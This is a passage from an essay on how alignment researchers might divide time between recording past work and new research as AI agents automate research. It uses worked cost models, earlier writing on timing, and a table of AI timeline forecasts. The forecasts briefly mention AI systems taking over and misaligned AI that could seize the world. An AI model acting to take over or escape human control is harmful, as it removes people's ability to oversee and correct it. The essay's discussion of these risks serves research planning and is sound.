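His worry about bad ideas is more serious. If current agent foundations research is heading the wrong way, giving it to future AI systems could entrench the mistake. The experiments by Liu, Chen and their colleagues didn't involve a human research agenda, but they give some reason to expect agents to stay close to what they are given. Charbel-Raphaël suggested giving AI systems less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and ways to verify results. Another reply to Nesov made a similar suggestion, that people should prioritise ways to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all.

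Nesov's argument depends as much on explanation as on new research, though it is usually read as a case for continuing research. He wants researchers to make as much partial progress as they can, and he expects the benefit to come through the prompts this lets them write. Outsiders can't write prompts that draw on whatever MIRI's researchers learned from their private project.

Wentworth, by contrast, has already explained his plan several times, so another restatement would give an agent little that it couldn't already find. An advance in the theory of abstraction would help more, because it could turn "clear up the basic confusions" into a task with a recognisable end. The argument therefore supports explanation when a researcher understands her agenda much better than anyone could from reading her work, and new research when she has already written down what she knows but is still stuck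 on a basic confusion.

### Doing research to stay able to judge it

Researchers get much of their judgement from choosing experiments and being wrong about them. If they stopped doing research to write down what they know, the judgement they recorded would eventually be out of date.

The evidence from other fields mostly supports this. The people who taught others to build the TEA laser had all built one themselves, and Thurston partly lost touch with his field while explaining it. These examples don't show how quickly a working researcher's judgement gets worse during, say, six months of writing.

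The judgement will still be useful after agents take over most of the work. Jurkovic expects a period when agents are very good at doing research but poor at managing it, and AI companies are eager to hire experts to supervise large numbers of them. The companies will look for people with a visible record, so new results could help an alignment researcher get one of these jobs. Redwood Research describes a similar stage in which AI systems are safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, and people make those choices until later systems can. This stage may be short, because human work could soon become too slow.

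The shadow evaluations suggest why practice matters for supervision. Graders who had spent months on the questions picked out the serious flaws more clearly than the AI reviewers did. But Kirgis and colleagues didn't compare these graders with experts who hadn't worked on the questions, so the study can't show how much that experience helped.

Researchers can pursue new results without doing all the work by hand. The researchers in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, an older set of interviews, considered forming hypotheses and planning vital, but their descriptions suggest that these took up relatively little of a project. If agents do the coding, a researcher may be able to choose an experiment, predict its result and see whether she was right several times a month instead of once, which could build her judgement faster.

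If she delegates and reads only an agent's summaries, she may also miss the strange model output that would have changed her mind. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that large volumes of agents' work will pressure reviewers to approve it quickly. A sensible compromise would be to read some of the raw outputs from every project and occasionally run a small experiment without an agent. No study has compared ways of maintaining alignment researchers' judgement.

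This argument supports continuing to do research, but not any particular kind. A researcher can spend a year on a large engineering project and learn little about which questions matter.

### Waiting until engineering is cheap

The main argument against producing new results now is that many of them will soon take much less work. In May, Clark concluded in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that everything needed to automate the engineering side of building today's AI systems already existed. He was less certain that models would have creative research ideas of their own. Africa predicted in March that agents would do nearly all well-specified alignment work within six to twelve months, and recommended that funders stop paying mainly for people to implement things. OpenAI's success rates for October were rising fast, but they suggest that agents weren't yet doing nearly all of this work.

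At the start of 2025, one AI safety researcher resolved not to begin any large project without a clear reason to do it then. They compared this to the "wait calculation" from discussions of space travel, in which a probe that leaves for Alpha Centauri in 2025 may arrive after one that leaves in 2040 if engines improve enough in the meantime.

The researcher suggested assuming that coding time halves each year. A project that needs 40 weeks of coding today would then need 20 weeks after a year's wait and 10 after two years, so it would finish in week 72 or week 114 instead of week 40. At this rate, no wait, however short, gives an earlier finish unless the project needs more than about 17 months of coding today. One that needs three years today would need 18 months after a year's wait, and so finish six months earlier.

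The comparison with space travel also fails because a researcher can switch to a better coding agent in the middle of a project, whereas a probe can't change its engine halfway to another star. If switching is easy, starting now never makes her finish later than she would by waiting. The good reason to wait is to save labour. By postponing the 40-week project for two years, she saves 30 weeks of coding, and she could spend that time on something agents can't yet do. Waiting is worthwhile only if she has such work to do and nobody needs the result in the meantime.

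The same researcher looked back at five papers from 2024 and described two as badly timed. One reported a competition in attacking and defending language models, and its results were specific to models that were soon out of date. The other involved a lot of engineering to test AI forecasters before good ones existed. A 15-page version might have been better than the team's 56 pages. The well-timed papers included one on a security weakness and one that gave other researchers a simple technique to build on. This is one person's assessment with hindsight, but it shows that waiting can improve a result as well as reduce the work it takes.

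Some results lose their value if they come late. A vulnerability should be found before attackers exploit it, and evidence about current models is most useful while developers and governments are still deciding what to do with them. New ideas also take time to spread. Other results depend on data that even a very capable AI couldn't collect faster. Another commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of ageing research, which will need measurements begun decades earlier. Alignment research depends less on such data, but automation couldn't shorten a year-long study of how people and AI agents work together.

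Waiting is also risky because nobody knows when to stop waiting. Some researchers imagine a final burst of safety work just before AI systems become too powerful to control, but they could easily miss that moment. Once AI makes engineering easier, capabilities research will benefit too, perhaps more than alignment research, because it has more metrics to optimise. By the time agents can run every postponed alignment experiment, people may have very little time to understand the results.

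In *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, Kim argues that benchmarks are worth working on now. Kim thinks progress on alignment methods may not matter much yet, because agents might eventually repeat a year of today's work on them in a day. But designing a good test of alignment requires deep understanding, and automated researchers could use the test as a target as soon as they arrive. Kim doesn't expect any fixed benchmark to remain reliable under such strong optimisation, and wants people to develop a process for creating and updating tests.

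Whether a piece of work can wait depends on how soon agents will do it well and how soon someone needs the answer. To judge the first, Africa looks at whether the output is easy to verify, how well the task is specified, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the work combines. The order below is a rough judgement based on both considerations, and individual projects will differ.

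| Kind of work | Can it wait? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running a known method on more models, or building large software tools for a single study | Usually | Agents are improving quickly at this, and the results may soon be out of date |
| Repeating a promising pilot at a larger scale | Often | The method is clear, but someone may need the answer for a decision |
| Proving theorems in an established framework | Sometimes | Africa expects agents to reach this 6 to 12 months after empirical machine learning, and people can often check the proofs |
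| Designing alignment benchmarks | No, though they will need updating | Agents will optimise whatever the benchmark measures |
| Turning a vague concern into a precise question | No | Africa expects AI to speed this up only about twofold by late 2027 |
| Finding urgent security flaws, or gathering evidence for a decision about current models | No | The result loses value after the attack or the decision |
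| Testing whether people can judge agents' research | No | People need the answer before handover |

Many projects combine several of these. The researcher with the promising experiment could spend two weeks deciding exactly what it should test and running a small version by hand, then leave the large version for an agent. She would learn early whether the idea is confused, and avoid spending months on code that an agent may soon write quickly.

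She would still need to write down what she is postponing. A title and a one-line question won't be enough for an agent in two years' time, or perhaps for her. The note should explain why the question matters, what the pilot showed and which result would make her abandon the idea. An agent that doesn't know why the question matters could easily miss the point, as the one that studied personas did.

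## How does the best split depend on the time left?

Writing up an old project takes time that the researcher could spend on a new one. An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose one of her failed attempts took three months, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will repeat it and a 50% chance that this person would find her record and heed it. On average, the record saves 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 months of work, or about six working days. If writing it takes 0.25 months, or roughly one working week, the return is 0.3 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 months saved per month of writing.

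A new result also saves work, because nobody has to produce it later. If her week of research yields something that would take a successor a week to reproduce, the return on that week is 1. Writing up has a slightly higher return, but a small change in any of the guesses would reverse that.

Now suppose automation cuts the effort research takes by a factor of 50. Repeating the failed attempt then takes much less work, so the record saves the equivalent of only 0.006 months, or about an hour, of today's work. An agent can also reproduce the new result with a fiftieth of the effort, so the week of research is now worth only 0.005 months. The record is still worth 1.2 times as much as the result.

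Cheaper labour alone therefore favours neither writing up past work nor advancing research. Automation affects the choice only when AI could recreate one output more easily than the other, or when people need one of them sooner.

### Changing the assumptions

The table gives the return under different assumptions, all of them still invented. Values are in months of today's labour.

| Assumption | Value of the record | Value of the same time spent on research | Return |
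|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Labour is 50 times cheaper | 0.006 | 0.005 | 1.2 |
| AI help cuts the writing to 0.05 months | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| AI help also makes research five times faster | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Labour is 50 times cheaper, but agents can't recreate what she knows | 0.3 | 0.005 | 60 |
| Labour is 50 times cheaper, but people need the new result before then | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.024 |

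If AI cuts the writing to one day, the return rises to 6, but only if AI speeds up writing more than research. Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If alignment research sped up that much and writing only fivefold, a day of research would be worth 0.6 months and the return would fall to 0.5. The 12-fold estimate is probably too high, because it comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Still, a researcher whose agent drafts her notes in an hour should check what else it could have done in that time.

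The two extreme returns in the table come from applying the 50-fold fall in cost to only one side. Suppose the record explains what her team wanted from a study, and nobody else remembers. Agents can't recover this by rerunning the study, so the record keeps its value while the reproducible result loses nearly all of its value. Now suppose the new result is a test of whether people can spot errors in agents' research, and a laboratory needs it before deciding on handover. Producing it after the decision would be no use, even at a fiftieth of the cost. A record of an ordinary failed experiment, however, mostly saves labour that will soon be cheap.

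Agents may also change how often somebody repeats a failure. If ten teams of agents each have a 20% chance of repeating it, the expected number of repeats is two and the return rises to 12. If the teams share their logs, only the first repeat wastes anything, and the return is about 5.4. So a human record is worth less to agents that keep good records for each other.

The starting case also assumes that a record can't do harm. A 5% chance that it discourages somebody from pursuing a good idea worth six months of work would cancel the whole benefit. The experiments in which agents with a record fell behind agents without one are some reason to take that possibility seriously.

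Finally, calendar time may matter more than labour. A week-long training run still takes a week when the agent supervising it costs almost nothing. If a laboratory has a month left before a decision, one avoidable failed run could use up a quarter of it. But agents can try several approaches at once, so a record of a failed approach saves calendar time only if the next step would have had to wait for that approach's result.

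### What she can't do later

Writing up past work involves two jobs. The researcher has to record what happened, including the parts that only she remembers, and somebody has to turn that record into a document that others can read easily. Waiting for automation makes only the second job easier.

Suppose one of her five days of writing goes on collecting files and explaining what they leave out, and the other four go on organising and drafting. She could do the first day's work now and leave the rest until agents can cut the time it takes her to a fiftieth. She would then spend a total of 0.05 + 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.054 months, for a return of about 5.6. This is nearly as good as having an agent that can already do the drafting.

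If she also postpones the first day's work, she may not be able to do it later. Suppose she forgets a fifth of what she still remembers about the project each year. She would remember 80% after one year, 33% after five and under 4% after fifteen. The rate is invented, and real forgetting is unlikely to be so steady. Some details fade within months, as the physicist whom Collins quoted had noticed. She may also lose files when a company closes an account, or lose access to the model that produced the results when its developer withdraws it.

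Keeping the raw record also helps because researchers don't know who will read it. A polished account covers the questions its author expected. A reader in 2031 who wants to know something else, such as how often a model refused to answer during a pilot, may find it in the logs even though nobody thought it worth mentioning in 2026.

Some records are still worth polishing now. Human colleagues won't read four hundred notes, and a team that is about to repeat her mistake needs two clear pages this month. She also needs to write down now which failures she thinks were serious, because the agents in the shadow evaluations were bad at working this out themselves.

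Some new experiments are just as hard to postpone. A researcher can measure how today's models behave only while she has access to them, and can study how people supervise today's agents only while people are doing it. Those experiments produce raw records that later researchers will want, so, like the folder, they should come before work that agents could do more cheaply in two years.

### One year, five years and fifteen years

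If agents take over most alignment research in a year, a researcher can probably finish one or two modest results before then. A project that needs fourteen months would finish too late to inform the decision to hand over. A day spent on notes would still be useful, and agents would read them while the models described in the notes were fairly recent. But the people deciding on the handover lack evidence now, and few researchers have time to produce it. The researcher would also still be around in a year to answer questions, so a written record is less necessary, though she couldn't answer thousands of agents individually.

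A short timeline can therefore favour new results if a researcher can finish one that people need for a decision this year. It can favour writing up past work if agents will soon be able to carry out her best idea cheaply, or if she knows things that nobody else has recorded.

The best split also depends on how long AI agents work as rough equals of human researchers before much better systems replace them. If that stage lasts three months, the agents have little time to use a researcher's records, and their far more capable successors may need those records less. If it lasts three years, the records could save work many times over.

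With five years left, human readers matter more. Newcomers can learn from a good explanation and spend several years building on it, and colleagues have time to find its mistakes. She can also attempt a research programme in which each result determines the next question. Forgetting is a much bigger problem over five years than over one, but agents will probably be able to write good drafts long before the five years are up, so she has little reason to spend months polishing old projects herself.

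With fifteen years left, many of the eventual readers haven't entered the field yet. How useful her records will be by then depends on whether the field grows faster than the records go out of date. If the number of readers grows by 10% a year and a record loses 20% of its relevance each year, its usefulness falls by 12% a year, leaving about 15% after fifteen years. If readership grew by 25% a year instead, its usefulness would stay constant.

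Her folder would also be a smaller part of the available record. Researchers who work through agents leave logs automatically, and by 2041 there could be fifteen more years of them, mostly about newer systems. Her notes on how to stabilise a 2026 training run would be worth very little. An account of how a badly designed honesty test misled the team that built it could still be useful, because people can make that mistake with any kind of AI.

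New results also go out of date. Scores for 2026 models would interest few people in 2041 other than historians. A long timeline therefore favours theory, teaching and explanations that outlast particular systems over technical notes and quick experiments, but it doesn't favour writing up over research in general.

### Earlier work on timing

Philosophers who study how to reduce catastrophic risks have also asked which work to do early and which to leave until later. Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Somebody who works on a distant problem may choose the wrong one, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

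Other work gains from an early start. If people are heading in the wrong direction, it helps to find out soon. Training is useful for longer when it comes early in a career, and recruits can bring in more recruits. Ord also mentioned what he called serial depth: some research has to happen in stages, each depending on the one before. He was least certain about this consideration.

Writing up shares features with both the work Ord would do early and the work he would leave until later. A record can change other researchers' course by leading them to abandon a bad agenda, and a clear explanation can help to recruit and train newcomers. Both are reasons to start early. But an author who polishes a document for unknown readers also faces what Ord calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing what will be needed. His answer was to build up general-purpose resources such as money and influence,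 which people can direct at whatever turns out to matter. A raw record has some of this flexibility.

When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey he cited gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, which left more than 25 years to find a better problem. A researcher in late 2026 can test ideas on systems that may closely resemble the successors that take over her work. Nearsightedness is therefore a weaker reason to put off research if those successors arrive next year, though still a strong one if they arrive in fifteen years.

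Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave another reason to prepare for early dates even when they are unlikely. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety, so one more person's work makes a bigger difference. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and that each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of an extra unit of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the total effort the problem will receive before the deadline.

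His first model compared work on AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work on AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"):

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant present work would be, and r is the total effort the problem will receive. The median guesses of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though his colleagues thought early arrival much less likely.

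The second model assumed that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today means 1% more effort at every later date. The comparison then depends on the ratio of past effort on the two problems, for which the median guess was 3. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes later work about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and warned that replacing one colleague's guesses with another's could reverse the conclusion.

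AI labour complicates the first model. If agents do thousands of researcher-years of work in the last few months before a deadline, the total effort is large even when the deadline is close, and one researcher's extra week matters less. She keeps her advantage only in work that agents can't do, or can't do in time. The second model suits explanation and teaching better than isolated results, because explanation and teaching lead other people to build on a researcher's work.

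The most recent of these analyses, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) by the research organisation Forethought, compares full automation of AI research and development by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Forethought estimates that the future would be 30 to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, provided that AI doesn't take over in either. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

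Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. It advises them to focus on the early end of a range of roughly two to ten years, and advises funders to focus on the later end because spending large sums well takes time. It also expects a 2027 date to leave little time for using human-level AI labour before superintelligence, which would shorten the time agents have to benefit from a researcher's records. Forethought calls several of the underlying probabilities "illegible guesses" and says the estimates could easily have favoured the shortest timeline on another day.

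An alignment researcher can use this to decide which future to prepare for, but not whether to prepare by writing up past work or by producing new results. Forethought says that detailed plans for using existing techniques are most valuable on short timelines, and making such a plan takes some of both.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts have recently moved by more than a year within a few months. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier.

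Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They infer from METR's findings that AI is already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance. Their different extrapolation methods now give arrival dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

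The evidence behind this change is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

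Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November issue of his AI newsletter, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people have overreacted. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has also become more confident that AI will arrive early. Ord's median forecast in *Broad Timelines* (2026) is much later. He gave the same median in a summer interview with Robert Wiblin, but said he couldn't rule out nine months.

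| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reported by Mowshowitz | AI systems take over | Could happen within 6 to 12 months (November 2026) |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
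| Mowshowitz | A superhuman AI researcher, as in Lifland's forecast | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Legg, reported by Inc. Russia | Artificial general intelligence | 65% by 2028, up from 50% (November 2026) |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away (March 2026) |
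| Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, quoted by Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 (quoted in March 2026) |

These people disagree less than their dates suggest, because they are forecasting different events. A company could prefer AIs to human researchers years before AI can do every remote job. None of the forecasts is specifically about alignment research, and a system that is superhuman at improving benchmark scores could still be bad at judging whether a safety argument holds.

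Forecasters' records give some support to the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Most people had expected too little, and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But people who were right to expect fast progress over 18 months aren't necessarily right about when AI will replace researchers.

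Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the main argument for expecting automation later. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with a clear right answer, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI struggling with real tasks that are much shorter than the benchmark ones. Naam adds that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and these systems are still improving, but data from real projects are more relevant than benchmark scores to a researcher deciding when to hand over messy work.

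### Planning without knowing the date

Ord argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, we should spread our expectations over many dates instead of choosing a side. He points to Kokotajlo's forecast in March for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance to dates more than 25 years away. Someone who planned only for 2030 would be badly prepared for most of the dates Kokotajlo considered possible.

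Slow projects can still be worth choosing despite this uncertainty. Ord allows about five years for a book to be written, published and have an effect, and sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. An alignment researcher who is unsure which forecast to believe should apply a larger discount. Suppose she gives half her confidence to Ord's forecast and half to one on which the book has a 90% chance of coming too late. The book then keeps 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% of its value, so it has to be more than twice as good as a quick project to be worth choosing. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so some books and courses would be good enough.

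Uncertainty about when automation will arrive affects whether a researcher should write up past work before or after doing new research, as well as how much time she should give to each. Suppose she gives equal chances to one, five and fifteen years, plans for five, and schedules her writing for the fourth year. If automation comes in one year, agents start work without a record of her project. If it comes in five or fifteen, she writes the record after forgetting much of the project. Spending a day on the raw record this month avoids both problems and leaves nearly all her time for research.

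An individual researcher doesn't have to prepare equally for every date. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, discusses planning mistakes, including choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. Cotton-Barratt and Ord both recommend a mix of efforts across a community. One researcher could spend the year on tests that laboratories need in 2027 while a colleague who teaches well writes a course for people who will join the field in 2030.

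Automation also arrives at different times for different parts of her work. She may already be able to leave most drafting to an agent, expect to leave routine experiments to one within a year or two, and have no idea when an agent will be able to choose her next question. If the 50-fold fall in costs reaches drafting well before research judgement, there will be a period when writing up takes very little of her time but her own experiments still produce things that agents can't.

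Mathematics may be an early example of this unevenness. Inc. Russia reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof was more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Within a week an outside specialist had completed a series of technical checks, but mathematicians still had to work out what the proof meant, and the institute that offers a prize for solving the problem hadn't recognised it as solved. Most alignment questions have no equivalent of Lean, so people could fall even further behind in understanding what agents produce.

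A deliberate slowdown could change the dates again. Amodei has called for one, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang don't. If developers held back new systems for several years, an alignment researcher would have agents that draft well and run experiments cheaply but still choose research directions badly. She could write up her old projects in a few days each and spend most of the extra time on research that needs her judgement.
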